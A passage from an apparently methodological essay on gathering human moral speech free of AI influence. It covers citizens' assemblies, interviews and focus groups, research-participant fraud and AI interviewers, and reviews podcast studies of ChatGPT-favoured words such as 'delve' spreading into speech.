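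The recordings also show how AI text gets into table talk. Someone asked how climate change affected Ravensthorpe, the neighbourhood where they were meeting. The assistant called it first a suburb and later a rural area, and mentioned floods, heat, drought and changes to growing seasons. Within moments, participants were discussing river flooding and failing crops as concerns to write down. They chose their own words, and somebody raised pest control, which the assistant hadn't mentioned, but most of the concerns had come from its answer. A transcript that identifies speakers by voice would attribute that answer to the facilitator who read it out, so a collector has to find and remove these passages.

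Participants in a German assembly on local democracy could question a chatbot at any time. A team at the University of Wuppertal had filled the chatbot's database with information from the assembly's experts. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) studied how it was used through observation, surveys and interviews, but the conference abstract describes only the study's design, not its results.

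Chwalisz and colleagues describe another approach, from Japan. After an expert has spoken, assembly members answer questions from a tool called Cartographer, which helps them work out what they think and what they don't yet understand. The results appear on a screen at each table before the discussion begins. One of the tool's developers, Shutaro Aoyama, has warned that such a system can become "ventriloquism with good UX" (UX means user experience). Members may repeat the tool's phrasing in the first few minutes of discussion, so a collector should treat that part with some suspicion.

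Members can also consult a chatbot that the organisers didn't provide. In one of the carbon-removal groups, a participant openly put the group's question to Snapchat's My AI during the discussion and read out the answer. The moderator asked her about it.

Seven of the eight groups included somebody who already used ChatGPT, so in an assembly that lasts for weeks, some members have probably asked a chatbot about the topic at home. This is an inference, because a one-day workshop can't test it and Chwalisz and colleagues mention members who prepare with a chatbot only as a possibility. Organisers could find out by asking members in a short survey at the start of each session.

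### What the final report leaves out

Few assemblies have recorded enough of their discussion to compare it with the final text. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) makes this comparison for an assembly of 19 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who spent three days discussing how to make the campus more sustainable. Everyone wore a microphone, and the recordings contain over 40 hours of audio and 6,300 speaking turns.

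A language model found 488 suggestions in the transcripts. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed 16. The researchers examined the 100 suggestions least like any recommendation and found that only 54 were concrete proposals. Many of the others expressed priorities and values, which don't fit in a list of policies. The 16 recommendations therefore leave out much of what a collector of moral speech wants. But the transcripts aren't public, because the study's ethics approval protects the students' privacy.

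Some assemblies now use AI to write the final text. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *Supporting Citizens’ Assemblies with AI Tools*, tried this in a Finnish assembly on energy consumption in winter 2025. They tested several ways of using language models to help produce a joint statement, which includes preparing questions for experts and summarising, ranking and editing arguments. They evaluated the trial by surveying members and facilitators and observing the sessions.

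The same team then ran a randomised experiment in spring 2026, in which about 400 university students discussed AI in higher education. For *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, they varied whether participants had AI help with learning about the topic and whether AI helped combine their viewpoints. Unlike a single pilot, this design should show whether either kind of help changes attitudes. Both abstracts describe methods but not findings.

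These trials, like those in Kirklees and Wuppertal, were research projects. An assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, in Luxembourg, is closer to ordinary practice. Its 40 members deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each received an AI summary in their own language, checked by a facilitator. Transcription, translation and summarising are probably the uses most likely to become routine. AI that writes members' contributions for them meets more resistance, and Chwalisz and colleagues class it among the uses that weaken deliberation. One facilitator told them that even sorting ideas into themes "is the heart of the process" and should stay with the members.

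A joint statement is a poor source for any one person's wording, even when it is written without AI. The typos in the English jurors' statement ("This must happened whist still ensuring") suggest that a person typed at least that sentence. But the whole jury worked on the text, so it doesn't show who contributed the principle "Doing your best for the people you love".

### Two assemblies on the end of life

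The French citizens' convention on the end of life opened in December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release, and finished the following April. Hardly any of its members can have used chatbots regularly, so its discussions are among the recent moral data least likely to have been influenced by AI. Recruiters telephoned random numbers and filled quotas for sex, age, region, type of area, education and occupation.

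Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who sat on the convention's governance committee, told Democracy Technologies that 185 citizens met nine times. About 76% of those who voted favoured some form of assisted dying, compared with more than 80% in the opinion polls she cites. The organisers put video of many plenary sessions online, but the small-group discussions are much harder to obtain.

The English jury was much smaller, but its organisers published more detail about who was in it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Jury* lists recruitment targets for age, gender, ethnicity, education, disability, region and local deprivation, all based on the census. The organisers also set targets for opinions on assisted dying, taken from a survey of 2,000 people in February 2024. Four of the 34 recruits withdrew before the start and two more were ill on the last day, which left 28 to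 vote.

| Should the law permit assisted dying? | Public, February 2024 | The 28 voting jurors at the start | Their final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 69% | 17 (61%) | 20 (71%) |
| No | 15% | 5 (18%) | 7 (25%) |
| Neither, undecided or don't know | 16% | 6 (21%) | 1 (4%) |

Campaigners on both sides have read too much into these figures. SPUC's *Citizens’ jury that backed assisted suicide law not “impartial”, campaigners warn* points to the 17 jurors who favoured a change at the start, and reports that another group, Care Not Killing, condemned the selection as flawed. But those 17 made up a smaller share of the jury than supporters did of the public. The original 34 jurors included 22 supporters, and five of the six who dropped out were supporters.

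Dignity in Dying's *Assisted dying a movement whose time has come* (2024) has the opposite message, that support increases as people get more time to consider the issue. Support did rise by three jurors, but opposition rose by two from a much smaller base. The totals don't show how many jurors switched sides. Even a random sample of 28 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the final 71% can't show whether deliberation moved the jurors closer to public opinion or further from it.

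The Council published an analysis of the deliberations and the joint statement, and in its interim report it promised a film that follows the jury. Anyone who wants the jury's actual discussions would have to ask Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that ran the sessions, whether it kept recordings and may share them.

### Who accepts the invitation

The Council's account of the recruitment doesn't include the number of people who registered, so we can't calculate the jury's acceptance rate. In a 2021 paper on selection algorithms, Flanigan and colleagues put the usual rate for citizens' assemblies at 2% to 5%. At that rate, the 7,000 letters would have produced 140 to 350 volunteers. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, had a slightly higher rate, with about 1,700 volunteers from 30,000 letters. But each letter goes to a household where every adult may register, so the share of invited people who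 volunteer is lower than the number of volunteers per letter.

The lottery then corrects the imbalances organisers can see. If few people without qualifications volunteer, the program gives each of them a better chance of selection. The English jury came fairly close to its targets this way. Of the 28 jurors who voted, 11 (39%) had a qualification above school-leaving level, compared with 34% of the population, and four (14%) had no qualifications, compared with 18%.

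The final group had a more serious gap in its representation of disabled people. About 7% of people in England have a disability that limits them a lot, so we would expect two among 28 jurors. The organisers recruited two, but neither voted. One of the jury's main reasons for opposing legalisation was that safeguards might fail to protect vulnerable people from pressure to die. The people with most reason to fear that pressure may well have put the argument differently.

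Quotas can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Suppose that a fifth of the population has watched a relative die in pain, and that 6% of these people accept an invitation to discuss assisted dying, compared with 2% of everyone else. For every 1,000 people invited, 12 of the 200 with this experience will accept, and 16 of the 800 without it. People with the experience will make up 43% of the volunteers, though they are 20% of the public. Quotas for age, sex and region could leave that figure almost unchanged, since people of every age and region have had the experience.

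The English organisers dealt with one such difference by asking volunteers for their opinion on assisted dying and setting targets for how many jurors held each view. This got the balance of supporters and opponents roughly right, but not necessarily the balance of reasons within each side. If supporters with a painful family story were more likely to volunteer than those who simply believe in personal choice, the jury would hear too many stories about pain even with the right number of supporters.

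People who decline also differ in how they feel about talking. Vincent Jacquet interviewed Belgians who had turned down such invitations. Some lacked time or doubted the event would change anything, while others felt unqualified to discuss politics or disliked speaking at meetings. A quota can't include people who avoid meetings, because everyone who fills it has agreed to attend. A collector would have to reach them another way, perhaps by interviewing them at home.

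### Who talks most

Some people who attend say very little. In the 1950s, Strodtbeck and colleagues studied mock juries of 12 people in the United States. In about four-fifths of the juries, the three most active jurors made at least half of all contributions. Men and people in higher-status jobs spoke more than their share.

In a later experiment on a moral question, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five people discuss and choose a fair way to distribute income. Overall, women spoke for less than three quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared when women were in the minority but the decision had to be unanimous, and when women were in a large majority and the group decided by majority vote.

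Even when a carefully balanced lottery selects the members, some can speak much more than others. If a researcher counts how often each moral reason appears in the transcript, the most talkative members will dominate the result. Counting how many people gave each reason is better, but it still misses those who agreed without speaking.

Facilitators can draw out quiet members, and software can enforce equal speaking time. Stanford University's online deliberation platform, for example, gives each member of a small group the same amount of time and then cuts them off. Chwalisz and colleagues object that some people need longer to make a point, and a facilitator told them that rigid limits could make anxious members withdraw. A limit could also cut speakers off just as they start to explain their reasons, so a recording with equal speaking times isn't always more useful.

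### Judgements formed under guidance

Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, so what members say on the last day is not ordinary public opinion. In Kirklees, concern about climate change rose both in the group with AI and in the group without it. With the MIT transcripts, the researchers could follow how one person's view changed. On the second day, one student voted to divest the university's endowment from fossil fuels. On the third, after experts raised doubts about feasibility, the same student moved to neutral, even though the proposal now allowed five years.

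The student had worried from the beginning that sudden divestment would take money from climate research and lower-income students. This moral concern seems to have stayed the same, while new information about what was practical changed the student's vote. If a survey had recorded only the two votes, the student's values would have seemed to change.

The reason to prefer such considered judgements is that many people have never thought hard about the question before being asked. In Civil Service World's *We ran England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying*, the Council says it commissioned a jury because polls "cannot offer a reflection of informed public judgement". The English results give this some support. In the survey after the jury, 70% of respondents would have limited assisted dying to people with six months to live. The jurors also wanted to restrict it to terminal illness,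 but after weeks of discussion they could not agree on any time limit. For a collector, their disagreement is more informative than a large majority for a limit that respondents may have had little time to consider.

The case against using these groups is that organisers choose the witnesses, the questions and the order of events. CAST (2021), a report on Climate Assembly UK, found that the design of such assemblies has an important influence on their recommendations, and that members often support more far-reaching policies than polls suggest the public would. If different speakers would have led the same members to a different judgement, the judgement they reached is partly the organisers' own. The members have also stopped being typical of the public. The English jurors put the good of society above the needs of the individual in their list of principles. They may have believed this all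 along, or come to it because people in an assembly are asked to think as citizens and not as patients or relatives.

A survey free of AI answers gives a better estimate of what the public thinks now than an assembly does. Assemblies are better for finding out which reasons people still accept after hearing the objections, and members voice more of those reasons than people do in most other settings. If organisers record from the first hour, they also capture members introducing themselves before any expert has spoken. What members say then is close to their original opinion, and a collector can compare it with what they say at the end.

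## Oral interviews and in-person focus groups

In-person interviews and focus groups let researchers hear what people think before anybody has briefed them. The researcher decides who speaks, on what subject, and with which papers or phones within reach, whereas somebody else decides this in parliaments, courts and most assemblies. This control makes it possible to keep AI drafting out, but the researcher's choices can also shape the answers.

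### Life stories, interviews and groups

An oral historian records somebody's memories, often for several hours over more than one visit, and usually deposits the recording in an archive. Moral speech comes up when the speaker explains, for example, why she crossed a picket line or never forgave her brother. One of the largest collections is the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimony about the Holocaust and other genocides, which has about 60,000 participants according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The foundation recorded most of the testimonies in the 1990s, so they are useful for comparison but aren't new moral data.

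People can misremember events for moral reasons. In the Italian steel town of Terni, the historian Alessandro Portelli found that many workers misdated the death of Luigi Trastulli, a young colleague whom police had killed in 1949 at a protest against joining NATO. They placed it in 1953, during the fight over mass layoffs. Portelli thought the error gave the death a cause they found worthy of it. The mistake is therefore part of the evidence for someone collecting moral speech, though a historian of the protest would have to correct it.

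Research interviews are shorter and keep to one subject. The 24 interviews in *The Right to Have a Family*, a 2025 study of fertility care in rural Queensland, lasted 45 minutes on average. That is long enough to ask someone for the reasons behind a judgement and then for the reasons behind those reasons.

A focus group brings several people together with a moderator. In a 90-minute group of six, each person speaks for at most 15 minutes on average, so the collector learns less about each of them than in an interview. But participants question each other in ways an interviewer might not dare to. They also hear others' answers before giving their own, which can change what they are willing to say.

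### From an email to a shared room

The formats below run from the least to the most insulated.

| Format | How AI could supply the words | Insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Written or email interview | The participant pastes the question into a chatbot and sends back the answer | Almost none |
| Telephone, or video with the camera off | The participant reads from a screen that the interviewer can't see | Low |
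| Video with the camera on | The participant reads from a window beside the call | Low to moderate |
| In person, questions sent ahead | The participant memorises an AI draft, but has no help with follow-up questions | Moderate, and higher for the follow-ups |
| In person, questions unseen, devices away | The participant rehearses answers to questions guessed from the invitation | High |

This order is a judgement. None of the studies described here measured how often people use AI in face-to-face sessions. Their high ranking is inferred from the format, because a person without a device has nothing to read an answer from. Telephone and video could arguably swap places, because a laptop on a video call can pass each question to a chatbot automatically, while somebody on an ordinary phone has to type it in.

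Researchers collecting moral text in writing have already received responses they suspected were AI-written. Victoria University of Wellington's *Something felt 'off'* describes a study in which people wrote stories about dating. Stories from earlier rounds were odd and irreverent, but many of the 60 collected in late 2023 were stilted or overly formal, and each was moralistic about what one "should" do. The researchers concluded, with the help of detectors such as ZeroGPT, that AI had written some of them. ZeroGPT's results are weak evidence because it often flags lightly edited human text, but the change in tone is still concerning. If AI text moralises more than people do, it will especially distort collections of moral expression.

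Participants can also type answers in sessions that are supposed to be spoken. *Participant use of artificial intelligence in online focus groups* (2024) describes online groups in which some participants insisted on using the chat box. The researchers judged that 9 of the 42 people who typed answers might have used a language model.

Software can also prompt people as they speak. Cluely, launched in 2025, follows a video call and shows its user suggested replies on screen. The interviewer would see the user looking at a screen, which is normal on a video call. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) describes proposed live assistants for interviewers, which would point out missed questions or suggest new ones.

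### Rehearsed answers and impostors

Participants can also memorize AI-drafted answers before a live interview. Data & Society's *Chatbots in Disguise* describes an interview with a man who had claimed to use chatbots for his mental health. Partway through he said, "Okay, I don't need to lie," and admitted that he hardly used them for that. He then explained that people like him work out from the recruitment notice whom the researchers want, tell ChatGPT to act as one of those people, and rehearse the questions and answers it produces.

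This account comes from one man who had just admitted to lying, so it is poor evidence of how common the practice is. But it shows that keeping the questions secret may not help if the invitation reveals them.

The man was also an impostor, someone who misrepresents himself to get into a study. Health researchers, who often recruit online and pay participants, report many of them. A 2025 review cited in *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* found that 18 of 23 health studies with online recruitment had received fraudulent responses. The 23 studies include surveys, and researchers who catch impostors are probably more likely to mention the subject. Even a few impostors matter a lot in small studies. For *Too little, too late*, a study of young adults with migraine, researchers screened everyone beforehand but still judged two of the three people in one focus group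 to be impostors. Another team interviewed Black people in England about life after a stroke for *Do I belong here?*, and excluded eight suspect interviews before analysing the other 20.

*Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* (Harden, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an online focus group run by the study's Los Angeles site. Some participants refused to turn on their cameras or showed only a black screen, and some would answer only in the chat. When the moderator asked what they knew about colorectal cancer, some replies matched web pages word for word and others read like AI text. The researchers ended the session early. In a second study, people who had hidden their faces and typed their answers agreed to use a camera or microphone once they heard that the $50 payment depended on it.

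Impostors and AI drafting damage a collection in different ways. An impostor may speak in his own words but doesn't belong to the group being studied, while a real patient who reads out a chatbot's answer belongs to the group but isn't speaking in his own words. The two problems often occur together, because someone inventing an illness has more need of a chatbot.

In the Queensland study, people could take part by Teams, by telephone or in person at one of four places. All three impostors chose Teams and kept their cameras off. Their mistakes about local services exposed them. Three cases are too few to establish a difference between formats, but they fit the ranking above.

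Nearly all these identifications are judgements, and some are probably wrong. Harden and colleagues concede that theirs rested mostly on circumstantial evidence. At their South Dakota site, staff distrusted emails that said "I identify as American Indian", because local people customarily name their tribe. This clue is sensible, but it could also exclude someone who grew up elsewhere or had asked a chatbot to tidy the email. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* reports that researchers suspected seven participants in two online groups but decided that neither interest in the payment nor staying off camera was enough to exclude anyone. Sharing a bedroom, for example, is an innocent reason to keep the camera off.

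Anyone judging an older collection should assume that nobody has removed impostor participants from it. A 2026 review, *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research*, considers it likely that many published studies include them, but found no retractions for that reason.

### A protocol for the session

The following protocol is for an interview in person. Each step closes a route that the others leave open.

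1. **Announce the subject and keep back the questions.** People need to know what they are agreeing to discuss, but "housing in this town" is enough. A notice that asks for "residents harmed by the night shelter" tells an impostor whom to play. Some people, including many autistic people, find it much easier to take part if they see the questions first. The collector can send them and label the interview accordingly.
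2. **Put devices away.** This includes watches and earbuds and, since the smart-glasses case in the High Court, any eyewear with electronics in it. A parent who has to be reachable can leave the phone with an assistant outside.
3. **Ask for a concrete experience before a judgement.** "Tell me about the last time you passed someone sleeping rough" should come before "Should the council keep the shelter open?" General verdicts are what a chatbot supplies most easily, and once people have announced one, they tend to choose stories that support it.
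4. **Follow up on what the person has just said.** Good follow-up questions ask about a detail, a cost or somebody who disagreed. They depend on the previous answer, so nobody can send them ahead.
5. **Ask about chatbots at the end.** For example, "In the past month, have you talked to a chatbot about any of this? What did it tell you?" Asked at the start, this would make people watch their wording. It also picks up AI influence, which the other steps can't prevent. Some people will deny it, so a "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes".

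Starting from experience is already normal practice in interviewing. The guide used in *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) moved from concrete experiences to feelings and then to general reflections. Factual details also help to expose impostors. After encountering 29 of them, *Symptom Management Following Radioactive Iodine Treatment in Adults With Thyroid Cancer* began asking applicants to name the hospital or clinic that had treated them. But too much checking turns an interview into an interrogation, and *Striking a Balance* warns that such measures should not disproportionately burden marginalised groups.

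A collector could test the value of the first step by sending the questions to a random half of the participants a week ahead and comparing the two sets of answers.

### What a follow-up can expose

Suppose a researcher is interviewing residents about a night shelter the council wants to close. Colin Marsh, who lives opposite, says without a pause, "Everyone deserves dignity and compassion, but that has to be balanced against the legitimate concerns of the local community." The researcher asks what happened the last time the shelter kept him awake. "There've been a number of incidents," he says, "and they've had a real impact on the community." She asks about the latest one. "Well, various. It's about balance, really." So she asks who he was angry with that night.

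"Angry? The council," he says. "No, the lad, if I'm honest. He was sat on our wall singing and I went out and shouted at him, and then I saw he'd got no shoes on."

Marsh's first three replies could be about any shelter. They suggest that he had prepared or borrowed his opening line, but they can't show where it came from. A chatbot may have written it, or he may have read it in a leaflet from the residents' association. His last reply is far better moral data, because he moves the blame from the council to the young man and then seems to wonder about himself.

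Impostors sometimes can't add detail to their first answer. In *We're on the journey now together*, a study of people close to someone with an eating disorder, a suspected impostor said that a friend had gone for "nutritional counselling and medication". When the interviewer asked where the treatment took place or what it involved, the participant only repeated that answer.

The same interviewer then meets Denise Walcott, who speaks in finished sentences. "A promise to someone who can't sue you is the one you've really got to keep," she says. She sounds more scripted than Marsh did because she was a union representative for 20 years and has been making this argument on doorsteps all winter. Asked who disagrees with her, she names her sister, who lives behind the shelter and hasn't slept properly for two years, and says she has never found a good answer for her. If the interviewer had judged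 by fluency alone, she would have suspected the wrong person. The smart-glasses trial showed that hesitation is no better as a test.

A determined impostor could rehearse vivid stories too, but would find it hard to prepare for every direction the conversation could take. If each answer invites five reasonable follow-up questions, three rounds allow 125 different conversations, and few people will rehearse for all of them to earn $50. This defence fails if a device is feeding the participant answers, so the second step matters even with a skilled interviewer.

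### AI interviewers

In an AI interview, a program asks the questions and a person answers them. In the largest recent example, over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. It interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The program asked a fixed list of questions and generated its own follow-ups. One question was whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what the person valued. The most common worries included jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%).

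The follow-up questions may have changed what people said they wanted. Many began by talking about getting more work done, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, other priorities came up, such as time with their families. People may have wanted these things all along, or they may have given a more admirable answer because of how the question was put. Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, so the same model had a part in both the questions and the results.

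The 80,000 participants were all Claude users who had agreed to take part, so the size of the sample doesn't make it representative of other people. Anthropic notes that asking about hopes first may have made the answers more positive. Participants also answered on their own devices, so they could have got help with the wording. One student in Japan described AI's influence unusually directly, saying "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion."

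Other projects have used AI to interview people about explicitly moral subjects. *What are human values* (2024) used a language model to interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about the values they would apply to three deliberately divisive prompts.

Guven and colleagues tested whether people answer a language model differently from a human interviewer. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either a person or a small language model about times they had needed academic help. The model asked 31 questions on average, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and elicited 65% more text in total, partly because it took 3 seconds to produce a question while a person took 39. The answers were about equally relevant. The researchers found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate advantage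 for the human interviewers. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the model skipped questions, and none of the other 21 did. The students were interviewed in a room on campus to keep out AI-written answers. Because they used their own devices, this could discourage AI use but not prevent it.

Asking people for their reasons can change their opinions. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) reports that people gave an AI interviewer fuller answers about politics than in an ordinary survey, but explaining themselves seemed to polarise them slightly. A human interviewer asking for the same explanations might have had the same effect.

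Social Science Space (2026) also objects that researchers have to specify an AI interviewer's core questions in advance, whereas a good qualitative interviewer may change them as the conversation develops. Some systems also don't keep the answers. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants talked to a voice-oriented chatbot, but most of the 66 submissions were AI-written syntheses of the conversation. The study recommends collecting full transcripts when possible, and research on moral wording needs them because a synthesis is in the AI's words.

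### Focus groups on how a chatbot should behave

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used focus groups to collect ordinary people's norms for chatbots. The team, at Google DeepMind, recruited 44 people in the United States from four groups with a history of marginalisation: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each community had two 90-minute sessions of four to six people, led by a professional moderator. Because the sessions were held by video rather than in person, the best protection against AI drafting was their early date, between December 2022 and March 2023.

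Before each session, participants read six to nine short conversations between a user and a chatbot, rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, and could write down their reasons. During the session, they discussed each conversation and rated it again, without seeing each other's ratings. In one conversation, the chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that he no longer counted as underprivileged and so couldn't get a scholarship. One participant objected that "you just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat". Another would have preferred the chatbot to admit it couldn't tell.

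The researchers turned the objections into 38 rules and compared them with the published rules for three chatbots. Ten of the 38 required impartiality, compared with one of the 23 rules for Sparrow (Google DeepMind's own system) and none of the 57 for Claude or the 11 for Meta's Llama 2. Although the researchers had chosen the conversations to raise the subject of harmful speech, only five of the participants' rules were about avoiding harm, compared with 25 for Claude and all 11 for Llama 2. Participants also wanted chatbots to back up factual claims and make fewer assumptions about the user.

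The rules don't show how many people held each view. Two researchers drew them up from notes and transcripts, and they included a rule even if only one of them had spotted it, so a rule might rest on one participant's remark. The researchers also worded the rules themselves. For example, they turned a complaint that the chatbot "came off as judgmental and mean" into "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." Someone studying how people express moral objections would need the transcripts.

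The absence of a subject also doesn't show that participants didn't care about it. Unlike Claude's rules, the participants' rules didn't mention existential risk, but the participants had spent 90 minutes discussing stereotypes and scholarships and had little occasion to bring it up.

### Who comes, and what they will say aloud

Bergman and colleagues used purposive sampling, which means choosing people for a characteristic that matters to the study. This works better for finding common reasons than rare ones. Even if nine people were chosen at random, they would include someone with a view held by 30% of their community about 96% of the time, but a view held by only 5% would be missing 63% of the time. Nine people are also too few to estimate how common either view is.

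Payment affects who comes. Bergman and colleagues paid $150 for about two hours, which helps people who can't afford to give up an evening, but advertising such a large sum publicly also attracts impostors. One solution is to recruit through people who know the area and mention the fee later. At their Los Angeles site, Harden and colleagues distributed flyers in barber shops and churches, though the flyers also linked to an online form. Travel is a bigger obstacle for face-to-face work. Harden and colleagues point out that travel and lack of time kept many people out of traditional research, which often relied on whoever was convenient. A collector who moves everything into a university seminar room to prevent AI drafting will hear from fewer carers, shift workers and disabled people. Interviewing them at home costs more, but it prevents AI drafting just as well if the phones are in another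 room.

People also adjust their answers to the person asking. In a 1968 Detroit survey, Black residents expressed more trust in white people when the interviewer was white. The effect is probably stronger for moral questions, because few people want to tell a sympathetic stranger that they stepped over a man in a doorway. *MimiTalk* (2025) suggests that AI interviewers may reduce the wish to look good, and the students who skipped questions only when a program asked them may also have felt less pressure to please. A collector who uses human interviewers can assign them to participants at random and check whether answers differ by interviewer.

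Focus group participants also face pressure from one another. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer, and they repeated it on about a third of those trials. They conformed much less often when they could write their answers privately. Later experiments have found conformity in judgements of moral dilemmas too.

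Bergman and colleagues' anonymous ratings are a good precaution, and paper slips filled in before and after the discussion would work as well in a room without devices. If somebody condemns an act on the first slip, defends it in the discussion and condemns it again on the second slip, the group probably changed only what that person was prepared to say. If the second slip matches what they said in the discussion, the others may have persuaded them, and the transcript may show which argument they found persuasive. Grouping people from the same community, as Bergman and colleagues did, doesn't remove the pressure to agree with the group. A Latino participant may find it easier to criticise a stereotype among other Latinos, but harder to say that it didn't bother him.

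## AI's influence on unscripted speech

Interviewers who collect participants' phones can be fairly sure that nobody is reading out a chatbot's sentences. But participants may have been talking to chatbots for months, and some of what they say may come from those conversations. This influence is nearly impossible to detect in one person. Researchers have looked for it in the vocabulary of very large collections of speech and in experiments on people's moral and political opinions.

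### "Delve" in 824,634 podcast episodes

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether words characteristic of ChatGPT have spread into ordinary conversation. For a much enlarged version in 2026, they gathered 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026 and kept only those in which at least two people took turns speaking. Human raters judged short clips as scripted or spontaneous from signs such as hesitations and self-corrections, and the team used these ratings to train a program to classify the remaining episodes by their sound. The program was right about 90% of the time on clips not used in its training, and it classified 824,634 episodes as spontaneous.

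To find the words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, the team used OpenAI's models to polish scientific abstracts written by people, and counted how many abstracts contained each word before and after polishing. A word's score is the natural logarithm of its odds of appearing in a polished abstract divided by its odds of appearing in an original. For example, a word that appears in 1% of the originals (odds of 1 to 99) and 20% of the polished versions (odds of 1 to 4) has odds almost 25 times as high after polishing, so its score is about 3.2. "Delve" had the highest score, at more than 4.

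Words also come into fashion for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers had to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They built a synthetic control, a comparison series of words that ChatGPT's release should not have affected. They started with words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and removed the closest synonyms of "delve", since people who switch to "delve" may say "explore" less. From the rest, they picked the 100 words whose use had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before the release, and weighted them so that their combined use matched that of "delve" as closely as possible over that period. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap between "delve" and this series after the release.

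In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the comparison series 13 to 18 months after the release (margin of error 22% to 63%). The team repeated the procedure on each of the 100 comparison words, and none showed as large a departure relative to its earlier fit. The rise was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, though the education figure narrowly missed statistical significance. The rise was only 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects, and the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

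Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped below the comparison series, by 15% in science and technology and 35% in the sample covering all subjects. By then the press was treating the word as a sign of AI text, and OpenAI's newer models were using it less. But GPT-4o, which became free to use around the time of the peak, still used "delve" heavily, so the decline probably began because speakers were avoiding the word.

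The increase lasted longer for other words. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common after the release, 13 of them clearly so, and "meticulous", "boast" and "showcase" remained more common. The researchers also tested 28 false release dates before the real one and found no general rise after them.

"Underscore" became less common in science and technology podcasts but more common in press releases from Congress. AI drafting is therefore a more likely explanation for the increase in press releases than a change in how people talk, although *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes that a rise in marker words can reflect both.

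Some AI drafting may remain in the podcasts too. The program that screened for spontaneity checked only a section from the middle of each episode, and the researchers counted an episode if it contained the word even once. An episode could therefore be counted because the host read out an introduction written by ChatGPT, even if the rest was unscripted. Repeating the analysis without the first and last few minutes of each episode would show how much this matters.

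### What podcast speakers can tell us

Podcast hosts and guests have chosen to talk in public, and many do it for a living. The effect was strongest where speakers probably read the most AI text, and it was absent among people discussing sport. The 44% is therefore not a sound estimate for a local focus group. The podcasts are more useful as an early warning of changes in other people's speech, since new expressions often start in one group and then spread.

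The study also can't show which speakers used ChatGPT. A guest who says "meticulous" may have picked up the word from a chatbot, a colleague or another podcast.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found weaker effects in a smaller collection. The study used 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier work had linked to AI, 20 came up in the recordings. Fourteen of these became more common, five of them significantly, while "realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common. Together, the 20 words rose significantly on an average weighted to limit the influence of very common words. A set of synonyms showed no significant change.

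The combined rate of the 20 words rose only 4%, from about 214 to 223 per million words. "Significant" and "align" account for all of that rise, and the other 18 words together became less common. Anderson and colleagues note that people may be saying "align" more because they are discussing how to align AI with human values. Lex Fridman's podcast, which often covers AI, makes up almost a third of the later words, compared with about a fifth of the earlier ones.

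"Delve" rose by 47% in this collection, close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found. The word appeared only about 30 times in the earlier recordings and 50 in the later ones, so the increase was not statistically significant. The two studies' results for "delve" are therefore more alike than their conclusions suggest.

They differ more in what they claim about the cause. Anderson and colleagues had no comparison series, and they point out that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have picked up and amplified an existing trend. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek says that "causality is really hard to show". The newer study's comparison series and false release dates make its causal evidence much stronger, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT also affected the comparison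 words.

### Picking up a chatbot's words

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people recruited online. Each participant played 12 rounds of a game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and the participant had to pick it out. The team had secretly told the chatbot to use one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" rather than "cup", and randomly assigned which word each participant encountered. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

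Because assignment was random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The experiment took place in one session, so we don't know how long the difference lasts. Participants were also describing the pictures for a future player of the same game, so they may have treated "mug" as the game's word for the object without adopting it in their own speech.

People also influence each other's speech, and Yakura and colleagues describe AI's effect as similar in size to those found in studies of human conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to each other.

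### A change of words and a change of values

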